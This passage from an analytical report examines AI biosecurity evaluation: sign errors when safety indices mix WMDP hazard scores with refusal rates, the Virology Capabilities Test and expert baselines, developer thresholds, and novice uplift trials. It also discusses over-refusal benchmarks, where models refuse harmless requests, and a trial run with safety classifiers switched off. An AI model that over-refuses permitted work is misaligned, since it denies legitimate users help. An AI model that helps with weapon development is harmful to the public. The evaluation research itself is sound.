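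The Systemic Risk Index of September 2026 deals with WMDP directly. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) describe the index in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. They tested 18 models on questions from 19 public benchmarks, which they sorted into the four kinds of risk that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI prioritizes: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Higher scores indicate greater safety, and each score has a letter grade from F− to A+.

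The dashboard shows WMDP scores inverted, marks the benchmark as "diagnostic" and leaves it out of the grades. The inverted scores run from 1.2 for DeepSeek's models to 9.9 for Meta's. These figures come from the dashboard's worst-case view, which takes each question's least safe result across several rewordings and a simulated work setting. A model that picks the right answer in any version counts as having the knowledge, which exaggerates hazard somewhat. If each question had five versions, a model that guessed at random on each version would be right at least once on 76% of the questions.

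The grade for weapons of mass destruction is the average of two tests, HarmBench and SOSBench, which both record how models respond to harmful requests. We can use the dashboard's figures to calculate how the grade would have changed if Emmerson and colleagues had added WMDP as a third test. Only the first column of scores in the table is theirs.

| Company | Score without WMDP | With WMDP inverted | With WMDP as accuracy |
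|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 85.7 | 59.8 | 87.8 |
| Google | 60.9 | 42.0 | 72.5 |
| Meta | 37.5 | 28.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek | 29.2 | 19.9 | 52.4 |
| Mistral | 9.4 | 9.0 | 36.9 |

All nine companies on the dashboard keep their ranks in every version because their WMDP results lie within nine points of each other. Anyone who checked only the ranking would miss the error. But the wrong sign raises each company's score by 27 to 33 points and gives DeepSeek a C instead of an F+. A sign error can therefore distort grades on an absolute scale even when every model has nearly the same hazard score.

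Adding WMDP with the right sign, by inverting it, doesn't improve on the published scores either. It lowers Anthropic's score by 26 points and Mistral's by less than half a point, which narrows the gap between a company whose models refuse most harmful requests and one whose models refuse very few. Emmerson and colleagues left WMDP out because they judged that it doesn't reflect the risk they set out to grade, and these figures support that decision.

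They bring capability in by another route, a slider that lets users decide how much it should count. The dashboard computes

score = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*,

where *s* is the safety score from the benchmarks and *c* is the model's result on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general capability score. At *w* = 0 only behaviour counts, and at *w* = 1 only lack of capability. Take an invented model with *s* = 75 and *c* = 60, and a weaker, less careful one with *s* = 40 and *c* = 20. At *w* = 0.5 the first scores 54.8 and the second 56.6. The order changes at a *w* of about 0.48, so a small movement of the slider decides which model looks safer.

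That result is defensible, since a weak model that complies with harmful requests may do less damage than a strong one that sometimes does. The formula is harder to defend, because it gives a high score only to a model that both behaves well and lacks ability. If risk is roughly what a model can do multiplied by how much of that its safeguards let through, either good behavior or lack of ability should be enough for a high score. If *s* is the percentage of harmful requests a model handles safely, a model with *c* = 60 and *s* = 99 scores 62.9 at *w* = 0.5, and a model with *c* = 20 and *s* = 60 scores 69.3. Multiplying capability by the share of harmful requests not handled safely gives 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for the first model and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for the second. The second is about 13 times as risky by this measure, yet the formula rates it as safer.

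Because *c* is a general score, the formula also can't show that a developer has removed hazardous knowledge from a capable model, unless the removal raises *s* by making the model's answers to harmful requests less useful.

None of these indices is known to treat a higher score on a hazard benchmark as safer, but the arithmetic allows that error and an index-maker could easily make it.

### Why correlations can't choose the sign

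*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (August 2026) comes closest to a measured example of mixed directions. In it, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models, partly to learn which averages of benchmarks an evaluator can estimate from a few questions. For each average, they picked 25 questions, choosing each one based on the model's earlier answers, and predicted the model's result on the whole set. They then calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and true rankings of the models, which they call recovery.

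Their clearest case involves HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. Models score higher on the first two by refusing harmful requests, and on OR-Bench-Hard by answering harmless requests that only look harmful, so a low score there means over-refusal. A high score is desirable on all three, but models that refuse a lot do well on the first two and badly on the third. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, while their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard were between −0.67 and −0.77, giving an average of −0.18 across the three pairs. When the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores, the average correlation became +0.78 and recovery rose from 0.79 to 0.96.

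The same reversal improved recovery of the average of all eight benchmarks from 0.65 to 0.82 when 25 questions were drawn at random. This was a bigger gain than any of the more sophisticated ways of choosing questions produced. Across seven different averages, those whose benchmarks agreed more in direction tended to be easier to recover, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

In this study, over-refusal was the metric that ran in the opposite direction to the others, and none of the eight benchmarks tests hazardous knowledge. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard made the average more coherent but not a better measure of safety, because refusing a harmless request then counts in a model's favour, and a model that refused everything would rank first. The reversed average measures strictness, which is how Fonseca Rivera and colleagues label it.

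Choosing the direction of each score by which tests rise together can give a hazard score the wrong sign. If hazardous knowledge and refusal correlate at +0.8, their raw average is internally consistent and easier to estimate from a few questions, but it treats greater hazardous knowledge as an improvement in safety. Inverting the hazard score corrects the error, but the two scores being averaged then correlate at −0.8, so the correct average has worse consistency statistics than the wrong one.

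Principal component analysis, which Ren and colleagues used to build their capability score, has the same weakness. When the metrics mostly rise with capability, it gives the hazard score a weight with the same sign as the rest. Inverting the hazard score beforehand doesn't help, because the method then gives it a weight with the opposite sign, which undoes the inversion. This is fine for a capability score, but for a safety index, someone has to decide whether a higher score on each metric means more or less harm, then choose weights that can't reverse that direction.

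Metrics may not belong in one average even when no one disputes whether a higher score is better on each. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' results, while three factors (strictness of refusal, truthfulness and harm in context) explained 77%. One refusal benchmark had a correlation of −0.56 with the truthfulness benchmark TruthfulQA, although a higher score is better on both.

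The Systemic Risk Index has a similar conflict in its cybersecurity results. Mistral's models score 98.8 for answering legitimate security questions but average 10.2 on the three graded tests of resistance to misuse, while Anthropic's score 54.6 and 73.3. Averaging all four tests equally would raise Mistral's score from 10.2 to 32.4 merely because its models answer almost anything. Emmerson and colleagues also keep the test of legitimate questions out of the grades, noting that a model that refused to write any code would look perfectly safe on the graded tests.

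### Four remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to show next to each metric's name whether a higher score is better or worse, as Li and colleagues do with arrows. A small user study suggests that people understand this information. Emmerson and colleagues let 21 volunteers explore their dashboard and then asked how far they agreed with 13 statements. Twenty agreed that it was clear whether a higher score was better or worse, but only ten agreed that they understood what the score does not represent. The volunteers were reporting their own understanding, and nobody tested whether they read a score correctly.

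Declaring a benchmark's polarity can also mislead readers. The note beside WMDP on that dashboard describes the benchmark as "scored in reverse" and adds, "so a high score is the worrying one". That is true of the model's accuracy, but the dashboard displays inverted scores, so the low numbers are the worrying ones. A reader who applied the note to the displayed scores would wrongly think Meta's 9.9 more alarming than DeepSeek's 1.2. Even a clear declaration prevents only the sign error and leaves the weights, the advantage for weak models and the trade-offs between unrelated metrics unchanged.

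The sign error doesn't arise when capability and safeguards are scored separately, as they are on SecureBio's dashboard. Its Bio Capabilities Index combines only tests of what models can do in biology, so a higher score on any component means greater capability. The dashboard uses separate measures, such as BioTIER, to report how well safeguards work. SecureBio runs each test with identical settings for every model so that the results are comparable.

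Concordia AI, which monitors models from 15 developers, also keeps separate Capability and Safety Scores for each kind of risk. WMDP results count towards the Capability Score, and refusal rates count towards the Safety Score. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a summary of its report for the third quarter of 2025, reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety. Averaging the two scores would have made it harder to see that the difference was in capability.

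Two separate scores, however, often don't produce a ranking. B has more hazardous knowledge than A and refuses more, so the two scores alone don't show which model is more dangerous. Concordia AI addresses this with a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. If A and B were the only models, both would be on it. The frontier identifies the models that deserve most attention, but it doesn't help a regulator choose between two of them.

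Concordia AI also publishes a Risk Index for each kind of risk, which suggests strong demand for a single number. It reports that the highest Risk Index of any model so far rose over a year by 31% for cyberattacks and 38% for biology. A running maximum can't fall, so these increases don't show that the typical model became riskier. The GPT and Claude families stayed at low risk throughout.

The safeguard score can itself hide a conflict between preventing misuse and helping legitimate users. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes some developers whose models refuse whenever in doubt, which hinders some legitimate users, and others whose models refuse very little and who trust their users. Counting only refusals will always give the first group higher safeguard scores.

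The first section's formula for risk multiplies hazard by the chance of release, so the result is close to zero if either factor is. In an average, one score near zero doesn't have that effect. Safety engineers define risk as severity times likelihood, and Yu and colleagues want AI benchmarks to do the same. Of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed, 79% reduce safety to a pass rate, and only 36 distinguish between levels of severity.

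The product of hazard and release depends heavily on how the evaluator measures the two factors. The table below shows each invented model's hazard score multiplied by the share of harmful requests it answers, then the same calculation with one change at a time. The first change corrects the hazard score for guessing, using the formula for four-option tests, so that 30 becomes 6.7 and 85 becomes 80. The second assumes that an attacker makes ten independent attempts and needs only one to succeed.

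| Invented model | Hazard × share answered | Corrected for guessing | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.0 | 2.7 | 29.8 |
| B | 8.5 | 8.0 | 55.4 |
| B after losing hazardous knowledge | 3.0 | 0.7 | 19.5 |

A is the riskier model in the first column, and B is riskier in the other two. Multiplication makes sense only if zero means none of the thing being measured, and a multiple-choice score of zero doesn't mean that. The refusal rate is just as unreliable, because it comes from a fixed set of prompts and a determined attacker will try others. Yu and colleagues show that models with similar failure rates on a benchmark can differ tenfold in implied risk when the estimate accounts for how common the harmful requests are in real use. The product is more consistent for the developer who removes knowledge, since B's risk falls sharply in every column.

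Minimum requirements avoid trade-offs between scores because a model has to pass each one. A rule might require any model with a hazard score above 60 to refuse at least 95% of dangerous requests. B would fail despite its truthfulness. The rule doesn't apply to A, so A would pass, and B would too if its developer removed its hazardous knowledge, which gives the developer a reason to do so. Many companies' safety policies already have this form. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve developers with such policies. A common element is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer must add new protections.

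Someone still has to choose the thresholds. Under the rule above, a model with a hazard score of 59 needs no safeguards and one with 61 needs strong ones, although WMDP's biology scores have a margin of error of about two points. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes a way to account for such uncertainty in software that reads invoices and bank statements, where a wrong amount matters more than a misspelt word. A system passes only if the upper end of the uncertainty range around its critical error rate is below the limit. The proposal is theoretical, but the same principle applies to refusals.

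This standard is hard to meet. If a model refused all 398 of BioTIER's dangerous prompts, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate would still be about 0.75%. To show a rate below 0.5%, an evaluator would need about 600 prompts with no failures. Even that result would apply only to requests that resemble the prompts, and attackers can make other kinds of requests.

A minimum also constrains a company only if the company can't lower it. The Future of Life Institute reports that some developers' frameworks lack quantitative thresholds or clear authority to act on them. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached their red lines.

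## What does it mean that a model outscores human experts?

Developers often use human experts' scores to set the threshold for a minimum requirement. A hazard score is hard to interpret without a reference point like this. For example, a model scored 52% on one virology test, which would be a poor mark in most exams but was higher than the score of every specialist who had taken the test.

### Four reference points

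Chance is the lowest reference point, and a score above it shows only that a model knows something. The next is the score of novices without any help, but a real attacker would at least have a search engine, so comparing a model with novices who can search the internet comes closer to measuring what the model adds. Comparing it with experts gives some idea of whether it could advise an attacker who can't recruit a virologist.

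The choice of comparison group can change the conclusion. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three groups on two of SecureBio's tests.

| Test | Novices with internet | Experts with internet | Novices with internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 22.2% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 31.0% | 41.3% |

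A model that scored 15% on the virology test would score well below the experts but three times as high as novices with a search engine. An evaluator who compared it only with the experts might dismiss it too early. The novice figures are rough because they come from just ten people, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy.

### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. It has 322 questions on laboratory troubleshooting, developed with 57 virologists. The topics include isolating viruses, modifying their genes and growing tissue cultures. The test excludes general molecular biology and openly hazardous material. Many questions come from unusual problems the contributors encountered in their own experiments. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52* calls them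 "Google-proof" because they depend on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people gain by doing a task and seldom write down.

Each question describes a situation in the laboratory, sometimes with an image, and then lists four to ten statements. This harmless, invented question has the same form:

> A dough has barely risen after two hours in a cold kitchen. Which statements are true?
>
> A. Moving it somewhere warmer would probably help.
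> B. More salt would speed up the yeast.
> C. The yeast may have been too old.
> D. Dough that has been cold can never rise.

Only the answer "A and C" earns the mark. Choosing A alone earns nothing, and neither does choosing A, B and C.

A question with *n* statements has 2ⁿ possible selections, so a random guess is right one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten. If the questions were spread evenly over lengths from four to ten statements, guessing would score about 1.8%, compared with 25% on WMDP. A score of 40% on VCT is therefore much further above chance than the same score on WMDP.

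The all-or-nothing marking also exaggerates differences in knowledge. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, their chance of getting a seven-statement question right is *p*⁷. A score of 22% then corresponds to judging about 81% of statements correctly, and a score twice as high, 44%, to judging about 89% correctly.

The researchers recruited 36 virologists for the human baseline. Each answered questions in their own speciality that they had neither written nor reviewed. According to Zhang et al., the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and help from colleagues.

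### The scores of 2025 and 2026

The experts averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8%. These scores cover different questions, since o3 took the whole test and each expert took only part of it. It is fairer to compare o3 with each expert on the questions that expert took, and by that measure o3 beat 34 of the 36 (94%). AI Frontiers reports that GPT-4o, which had been public for almost a year, already did better than 53% of the experts.

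Newer models score higher. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that it beat every expert, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives GPT-5.6 Sol a slightly higher score than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports GPT-6 Astra's score, the highest that SecureBio had recorded by September 2026.

In July 2026 SecureBio also released a second version of the test, with 279 questions, 107 of which need no image. Experts averaged 21.1% on those 107. Reflection used the same 107 questions to compare open models.

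| Who took the test | Score | Questions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 22.1% | Parts of the original test | Center for AI Safety |
| o3 (2025) | 43.8% | Original test | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | Original test | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | Original test | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.8% | Original test | OpenAI |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 56.4% | Second version, text only | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
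| Beam (open) | 52% | Second version, text only | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

SecureBio's score for Astra leaves out questions that the model refused. OpenAI's own run scored Astra at 55.8% with refusals counted as wrong and 63.1% with them counted as right. Either way, Astra's score is at least two and a half times the expert average. The open models are not far behind on the part of the test they took.

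### Is a score above the experts' the same as expert help?

The conditions of the baseline probably held the experts back. A virologist with a failed experiment can normally think about it for days, ask a colleague and run a control, but will miss things when working alone for half an hour. People also try harder when they earn more for right answers. (Zhang and colleagues paid an hourly rate, with no performance bonus, to most of the novices who took written tests, which gave them little reason to cheat but also little reason to persist.) On the other hand, the experts could search the internet, while the models in Reflection's comparison had no tools. To match Astra, the experts would also have to raise their average score by a factor of about 2.6, which seems a lot to expect from extra time and money.

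The choice of questions is a more serious problem. The contributors drew on unusual difficulties and avoided questions whose answers are easy to find, so the test was bound to be hard for other virologists. They averaged 22.1%, but they might solve nearly all the routine problems in their own laboratories, and on those problems a model's lead could shrink or disappear. A model that has read widely has an advantage on rare problems, which a person may know only from experience. Still, rare problems are also the ones an attacker would find it hardest to get help with elsewhere.

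When experts answer few questions each, luck affects a model's percentile more than it affects the experts' average score. An expert who would score 22% in the long run could score anywhere from about 4% to 40% on 20 questions by luck alone. Much of this luck cancels out in an average over 36 people, but not when a model is compared with one person at a time. On World-Class Biology, SecureBio's test of very rare knowledge, GPT-5.5 beat every expert except one, who had answered just two questions. Such luck tends to lower a very strong model's percentile, because it lets a few experts beat a model that they would lose to on a longer test. Because the group is small, beating 34 of 36 virologists is compatible with beating anywhere from about 82% to 98% of similar virologists, even without any luck in the individual scores.

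Despite these points, leading models know more of the answers to this test than most virologists do. It is harder to infer from the test how much they would help someone in a laboratory. Every VCT question contains a specialist's description of what went wrong, and the statements already include the right explanation. A person at the bench has to notice which details matter, describe them and then carry out the advice by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) points out that people often read such tests as predictions of usefulness to novices, although experts write the questions in technical language. Novices often can't ask a precise question or recognise a bad answer, as an expert can.

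Results on open-ended tests suggest that the format explains some but not all of the models' lead. OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, a set about errors in published laboratory procedures, so that test-takers must find the error and write a short correction. GPT-6 Astra, which more than doubled the virologists' average on VCT, scored between 41% and 45% on these questions, depending on how refusals are counted. That is below the 80th percentile of 54% for 19 scientists with doctorates. But on TroubleshootingBench, which also requires written answers and uses unpublished procedures, Astra scored at least 48%, above the 80th percentile of 36.4% for 12 scientists.

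Users may also not get the full benefit of a model's knowledge. On SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, Zhang and colleagues found that the best model alone scored 49.2%, while experts scored 32.5%. Novices who could consult several models scored 25.3%, even though they could have copied a model's answers. On the pathogen test, however, the novices matched the average model almost exactly. Trials in which people carry out the work are a better test of how much users gain from a model than any comparison of exam results.

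GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. SecureBio's own specialists, who questioned the model at length, found that it gave experts meaningful help on tasks with harmful uses, but that human input "remained necessary" because the model's judgement and perspective were limited.

### The benchmark authors' replies

Dan Hendrycks, who helped to build VCT, and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers that its questions mirror the problems virologists face in the lab, which makes it "a reasonable proxy of genuinely useful virological ability". Such practical questions answer an older complaint about WMDP, that it tests theory. Epoch AI agrees that VCT is much more informative about biological risk than WMDP, whose questions it compares to a science quiz, but remains sceptical of inferring real help from multiple-choice results. The experts answered questions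 in their own fields, so broad but shallow knowledge of virology isn't enough to explain the model's lead.

Another reply is that a model can be dangerous before it can guide a novice all the way to a weapon. Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that no freely available model of 2025 could create and release a virus for a user with no expertise, but they argue that troubleshooting help removes obstacles for anyone who works with viruses. The VCT researchers likewise conclude that expert-level troubleshooting of virology methods "should itself be considered a highly dual-use technology", meaning one with both peaceful and harmful uses.

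Hendrycks and Hiscott go further and say that models increase the risk by orders of magnitude, since the top virology programmes have produced a few hundred virologists, while hundreds of millions of people use AI models. That calculation assumes that people who use a model gain a virologist's skills, and the novices' results don't support that assumption. But the fraction of users who gain those skills wouldn't have to be large. If one in 100,000 did, 300 million users would include 3,000 of them. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how small the fraction is, which a benchmark score can't show.

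### Expert baselines on other tests

Other hazard tests have expert baselines, but these are measured in different ways. For WMDP, AI Frontiers gives a human baseline of 60%, compared with about 87% for OpenAI's o1, but doesn't describe who the experts were or how they took the test. After the correction for guessing, those scores correspond to knowing about 47% and 83% of the answers. On the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, o3 scored 78%, about the same as the expert average of 79%.

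SecureBio's reference figures are 33% for its molecular biology test and 31% for its pathogen test, each slightly above the median expert's score on questions matched to their field. For World-Class Biology the figure is 14%, which is above the mean score of biologists with doctorates. A mean can be quite different from a median when a few people score very high. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that every model tested beat the median expert on all three tasks in ABC-Bench, which tests agents on work such as designing DNA fragments.

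OpenAI sets its thresholds higher. The table below gives two figures for Astra, the lower with refusals counted as wrong and the higher with them counted as right.

| Test | OpenAI's threshold | How OpenAI derived it | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.8–63.1% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.4–63.5% |
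| ProtocolQA, written answers | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.4–45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | Score of the experts' most common answers | 63.3–90.0% |

The last threshold is stricter than it looks, because a group's most common answer is usually more reliable than one member's. If 11 people were each right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 75% of the time. The thresholds based on 12 and 19 people are imprecise. For example, the 80th percentile of 12 scientists depends on two or three of their scores.

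### Using experts to rule a danger out

Developers use these thresholds mainly to decide when they can no longer rule out a danger. OpenAI's "High" level for biology covers models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. If a model scored well below good scientists on troubleshooting, OpenAI would have some evidence that it couldn't give such help. When a model scores above the threshold, OpenAI lacks that evidence, but the score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. Astra passed three of the four thresholds, one of them only when refusals are counted as correct. OpenAI treats Astra as High as a precaution and says that further laboratory studies could change this conclusion.

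Anthropic reasoned the same way in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's statement that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" and considers the decision to apply the protections largely justified, even though it finds no strong evidence in the existing tests that models enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. The two judgements are compatible because precautions require less evidence than a claim that the danger is real.

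If the worry is that a model will help novices, a threshold at the 80th percentile of experts is questionable. Four in five virologists would fall below it, and many of them have enough skill to do serious harm. Hendrycks and Hiscott warn that company thresholds can be so high that a real virologist would not count as a concern. A threshold nearer to the 5% that novices score with a search engine would be safer, but it would also flag almost every capable model, including many that would give novices little practical help. The choice depends on how a developer weighs unnecessary safeguards against a missed danger.

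A saturated test is no longer useful for this purpose. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four tests, TroubleshootingBench and the tacit-knowledge test, because both may be saturated.

Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" even though Beam scored 30.9 points above the experts on VCT's text questions. Reflection compared Beam with other open models and considered whether releasing it would add materially to the existing danger. It also took into account refusals and a small human trial. If similar models are already available, the added risk may be small. But under this rule, every model in a long series of releases could receive the lowest rating if each was only slightly more capable than the last, even as the capability of open models kept rising.

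Human baselines are least useful for OpenAI's "Critical" level, which covers models that could help experts develop new and highly dangerous threats, or carry out the whole process without human intervention. Outscoring experts on existing knowledge doesn't show that a model can do either. OpenAI therefore has models predict the results of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished. In one test, a model sees measurements for about half of a set of mutations in a human protein and predicts the rest. After internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, OpenAI provisionally set the threshold at predictions that account for 60% of the variation in the measurements. Astra's predictions accounted for 40%, and the model also missed the thresholds on the other three tests at this level.

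## Does a high score predict real help to someone planning harm?

Models that score well on hazard tests have helped novices a great deal with written questions and computer tasks. In a laboratory, models of the same generation have helped novices much less, and possibly not at all. A hazard score measures how a model performs alone, but the help a person gets from it also depends on their ability to ask useful questions, judge the answers and act on them.

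### From a right answer to a completed harm

Several inferences lie between a correct answer on WMDP and a real attack, and no single test covers them all.

| Step | How evaluators test it | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a right answer | WMDP | Producing the answer without options |
| Recalling and explaining | World-Class Biology, ProtocolQA with written answers | Whether a novice would know what to ask |
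| Troubleshooting | Virology Capabilities Test | Noticing and describing the fault |
| Planning a whole project | Trials in which people write plans | Whether the plan would work |
| Laboratory work | Trials in which people carry out procedures | Finding a laboratory and materials |
| Completing the harm | No test | Everything |

Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. On a multiple-choice test, a model may pick a correct answer that it couldn't have produced without seeing the options, sometimes because the options contain cues. A plan that a grader rates highly may fail in practice, and a person who succeeds in a well-stocked laboratory may be unable to set up a laboratory themselves.

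Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, divide a biological attack into six stages: planning, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evading detection. If *p*₁ is the chance of getting through the first stage, *p*₂ the chance of getting through the second after succeeding at the first, and so on, then

*P*(success) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₆.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice with a search engine has a 50% chance of completing the planning stage and then a 1% chance of completing everything after it. The overall chance is 0.5%. A model that made good planning certain would double it to 1%. Help with a single stage can multiply the overall chance by at most 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance of completing that stage without the model.

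Anterola and colleagues argue that large gains at the informational stages may therefore change the real risk very little while the physical stages stay hard. They are right about the absolute probability, which rises by half a percentage point in the example. But that rise doubles the probability, so if many people tried, the expected number of successes would also double.

Some stages can also be easier to complete because there is more than one route through them. If a stage has two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Anterola and colleagues think acquisition and delivery each have multiple independent routes, so a calculation that assumes only one will understate the risk.

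Sophisticated biological attacks have almost never happened in modern times, so experts have to estimate the probabilities in such calculations, and nobody can check the results against experience. Existing tests mostly cover planning and part of enhancement, and evaluators have no agreed way to measure what AI adds to formulation or delivery.

### Novices at a computer

The study by Zhang and colleagues found the largest gains. Novices worked on eight sets of biology tasks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the coding and design tasks, and most did only one.

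Novices with AI were roughly three and a half times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The headline figure, "4.16× more accurate", is an odds ratio, which compares right answers per wrong answer in the two groups. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the "more accurate" wording. Novices with only the internet got about 5% right, or one right answer for every 19 wrong ones. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, close to the "over 17%" that Zhang and colleagues report. The effect is large, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, excludes a small one.

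Novices with AI outscored the control group on seven of the eight sets. On a task that involved designing DNA fragments, they averaged 77.8% and the control group averaged 16.7%. The exception was a long virology task, on which the control group scored 58.2% and the novices with AI scored 53.4%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task. They suspect that this removed most of the advantage of having AI, because participants only had to interpret the paper, not find it. If so, much of the models' help on the other sets was in finding information. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

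Most of these tasks are themselves benchmarks, so it is unsurprising that a person can score higher on them with help from a model that also does well on them. Novices were able to get at a model's knowledge, and nearly 90% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty with its safeguards, but the result doesn't show that they could use that knowledge outside these tasks.

### Novices and experts writing plans

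Planning trials come a step closer to misuse, since participants write a plan for a biological attack or a difficult laboratory project, and experts grade it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviews the early trials. In the first, small groups of students used chatbots to plan an attack, and the researchers concluded that the technology would make dangerous agents widely accessible. The trial had no comparison group, so nobody could tell how far the students would have got with a search engine.

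In studies published in 2024, RAND and OpenAI compared people who had AI with people who did not. RAND recruited 45 people, but *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) notes that they worked in only 15 teams, with models from the summer of 2023. The teams with AI did not write significantly more viable plans. The *p*-value was 0.64, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least as large in about 64% of such studies. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and also found no significant gain.

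OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave people no measurable help with planning, although its WMDP biology score was already within about five points of the best in the second section's table. That left little room on WMDP's scale for newer models to score higher. GPT-4 could still have given help too small for OpenAI to detect, but an evaluator clearly can't tell from a few more points on WMDP how much more help a newer model gives.

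More recent planning trials come mostly from developers. Anterola and colleagues collect results from developers' system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. In Anthropic's trials, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols as people without it. The ratio was 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, just below the 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and made more critical errors. For Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic reported "no single plan judged both highly uplifted and likely to succeed". OpenAI called the uplift from GPT-5.5 "modest".

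The Anthropic figures come from small samples and have no confidence intervals, so the rise from 1.82 to 1.97 and the later fall may both be noise. Ratios also depend on the baseline. Epoch AI points out that in one trial of Claude Opus 4, on acquiring biological weapons, the internet-only group scored 25% and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that, or 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could reach the threshold. Anthropic didn't publish the range of the scale or the grading rubric, so outsiders can't tell whether this was a flaw.

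The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a trial of Reflection's Beam model that was too small to establish much. Twenty people with no scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which scientists had already reconstructed and described. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open model. An expert graded the plans against a rubric of 14 elements. The rubric's designers had left out several key elements so that the rubric itself would not help anyone.

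The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. But eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten with Beam. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1.

Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The low scores show that most participants couldn't write a usable plan in five hours with either model. But no group worked with only the internet, so the study can't establish how much a model added.

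### The laboratory trials

In a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested practical skill directly. They asked ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet.

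On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. With groups this small, chance alone would give the AI group at least as large a lead about a quarter of the time for the first result and half the time for the final one. Staff also helped participants who were stuck, which makes the final totals even harder to interpret.

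Romero-Severson and colleagues think the procedure was too easy, since AI has little room to help novices who can succeed without it. They recommend tasks that few or none of the control group can complete. A much larger trial in the summer of 2025 shows the danger of making the tasks too hard.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial in which Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. After giving everyone four hours of training in using AI, the researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers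 (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off.

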